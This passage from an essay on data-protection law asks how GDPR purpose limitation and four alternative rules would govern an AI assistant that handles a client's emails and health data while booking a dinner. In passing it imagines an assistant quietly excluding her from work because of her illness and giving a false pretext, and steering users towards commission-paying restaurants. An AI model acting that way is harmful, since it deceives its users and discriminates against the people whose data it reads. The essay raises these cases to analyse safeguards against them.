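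It would also make a lot depend on which measure is chosen. Users may leave a bad booking unchanged out of politeness, so the figure could improve while the dinners get worse. Biega and Finck point out that a company could measure the average improvement for all users or the improvement for the individual whose data it collects. Training on Ana's emails might pass by the first measure but would almost certainly fail by the second, because Ana doesn't use the assistant.

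### When assessors disagree

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party acknowledged in 2013 that countries applied purpose limitation differently and that studies had found its wording very open-ended. It still considered the principle "sound and valid". It blamed the lack of a common interpretation, and added that different national approaches sometimes led to the same result anyway. It wanted legislators to adopt a list of factors specific enough to be meaningful but general enough to be flexible. The GDPR now contains such a list.

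A draft of the GDPR would have let the same controller use data for an incompatible purpose if its legitimate interests outweighed those of the data subject, but legislators left this exception out of the final text. The Working Party feared that this kind of exception would erode the principle, while Moerel and Prins defended it as the only feasible way to protect people.

Assessors who share a list of questions can still reach different answers. The two who considered a permanent note of Ana's diagnosis filled in all five factors and still disagreed. But few assessors would accept leaving Ana out of a project because she once asked for a gluten-free lunch, just as examiners who argue over a borderline essay can usually agree on which essays fail. The fourth premise shows that the rule is uncertain in borderline cases, but assessors can still apply it to clear ones.

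To reduce the uncertainty, Biega and Finck suggest that if a company measures performance for each purpose, two purposes might count as compatible when their measures rise together. Their example is an online shop that uses ratings of hiking gear to recommend hiking clothes, because customers who like a brand of one tend to like the same brand of the other. They warn that such correlations can be spurious. Two purposes can also be incompatible when the correlation is real. Knowing that Ana is coeliac improves the choice of restaurant and may also improve predictions of who will be awkward to accommodate at a remote site. Both measures would rise, even though the second use harms her.

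Uncertainty about borderline cases also tends to favour the controller, because the controller assesses them first and nobody else may ever review that assessment. An agent that makes thousands of borderline decisions a day increases this advantage. The critics' strongest point is that purpose limitation constrains an organisation little when it writes the purpose itself, judges what is compatible with it and keeps no record that others can check.

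### Four alternatives, applied to the dinner

Another rule might do better, so the table compares purpose limitation with four alternatives. In this version of the dinner, Ana is a client of the consulting firm and also works on some of its projects as an outside consultant. The column on bans assumes that the law forbids both training on private messages and using health data to allocate work.

| Step | Purpose limitation | Ban harmful uses only | Balance all interests | Flat bans | Loyalty to the user |
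|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the thread about Ana's lost job | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it helps the user |
| Keep a permanent note of her diet | Only for a compatible purpose | Yes | Perhaps, with limits | Yes | Yes |
| Leave her out of a project because of it | Very likely not | No, if the law lists it | Probably not | No | Yes, if it suits the user |
| Train future models on her emails | Very hard to justify | Yes, unless the law lists it | Disputed | No | Only if it does not harm the user |

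Mayer-Schönberger and Padova would regulate what organisations do with data and rely less on individual consent. They compare this with food, medicines and cars, where consumers can't judge the dangers and the state sets standards. Before each use of data, organisations would have to assess the possible harm and reduce it. Koops similarly wants more protection when somebody makes a decision about a person.

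This protects Ana whatever the user has agreed to, and "Do not refuse people work because of an illness" is clearer than any compatibility test. But the assistant could read all her correspondence, and she would have no grounds for complaint until somebody misused it. Misuse would be hard to prove, because an assistant that knows about her illness might leave her out and explain that another consultant's skills were a better match. The surest way to prevent this is to keep the diagnosis from the assistant. Moerel and Prins, who are otherwise critical of purpose limitation, reject purely use-based rules because companies and governments would collect data without restraint.

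The gain in clarity is also smaller than it looks, because an inspector would still have to judge purpose. If an assistant checked Ana's diet, for example, the inspector would have to decide whether it was planning the catering or choosing the staff.

Moerel and Prins would replace the separate tests with a single test of whether a legitimate interest justifies the processing, from collecting the data to destroying it. In *Purpose or Interest*, Moerel imagines a phone app that tracks its user's movements and calls to predict who will catch influenza, and a similar app run by the World Health Organization during a pandemic. The apps have the same purpose, but people would probably feel differently about them because they serve different interests.

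One could reply that the purposes are the same only when described loosely. "Help a customer avoid infected friends" and "slow an epidemic" are different purposes, and a controller required to be specific would have to say which it meant. Still, the example shows that purpose limitation can miss whose interest a look-up serves, which matters a great deal. Looking up Ana's diet may protect her health or help a grocery company sell to her.

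For the dinner, a balancing test would require the assistant to consider Ana's interests at every step. The user's wish to guess her budget would weigh little against her embarrassment, so the assistant should leave the thread about her job alone. The provider also could not avoid the test by citing a contract with the user. Moerel and Prins think companies often misuse contracts and consent to justify processing that would fail a balancing test.

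A legitimate interest test would be less predictable. "Legitimate interest" is no more precise than "purpose", and the provider that does the weighing wants a particular result. An agent might have to repeat the weighing at every tool call, without anything as simple as a task to compare the call with. Moerel and Prins keep more of the old rule than their title suggests, because the controller would still have to specify its purpose before collecting data and limit the data to what the interest requires.

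A flat ban on named sources or uses is the clearest option. It would have prevented both the training and the staffing decision in the table without requiring anyone to weigh five factors.

But a ban protects only against what its drafters thought of. Unemployment is not health data, so neither ban in the table covers the thread about Ana's job. A ban on reading any private messages would cover it, but would also rule out email assistants. Koops's idea of separate laws for particular problems, such as profiling or mass surveillance, might allow narrower bans that fit each setting better, though with gaps between them.

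**Loyalty to the user.** A lawyer or trustee must put the client's interests first. A similar duty for agents would forbid providers from steering users towards restaurants that pay them a commission. Purpose limitation does little to prevent this, because "choose a restaurant" describes an honest recommendation and a paid one equally well. A duty of loyalty also covers tricks that no legislator has foreseen. The user's best interests are an open-ended standard, but users would probably recognise many breaches.

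A duty of loyalty to the user offers Ana almost no protection. A loyal assistant might read everything she has ever written in order to please its user, and one working for a manager might try to find out whether she is pregnant. If the assistant also owed loyalty to Ana, it would again have to balance conflicting interests. Other rules limit the loyalty that human professionals owe. A lawyer may not open the other side's post, even to help a client, and an assistant would need a comparable rule for Ana's messages.
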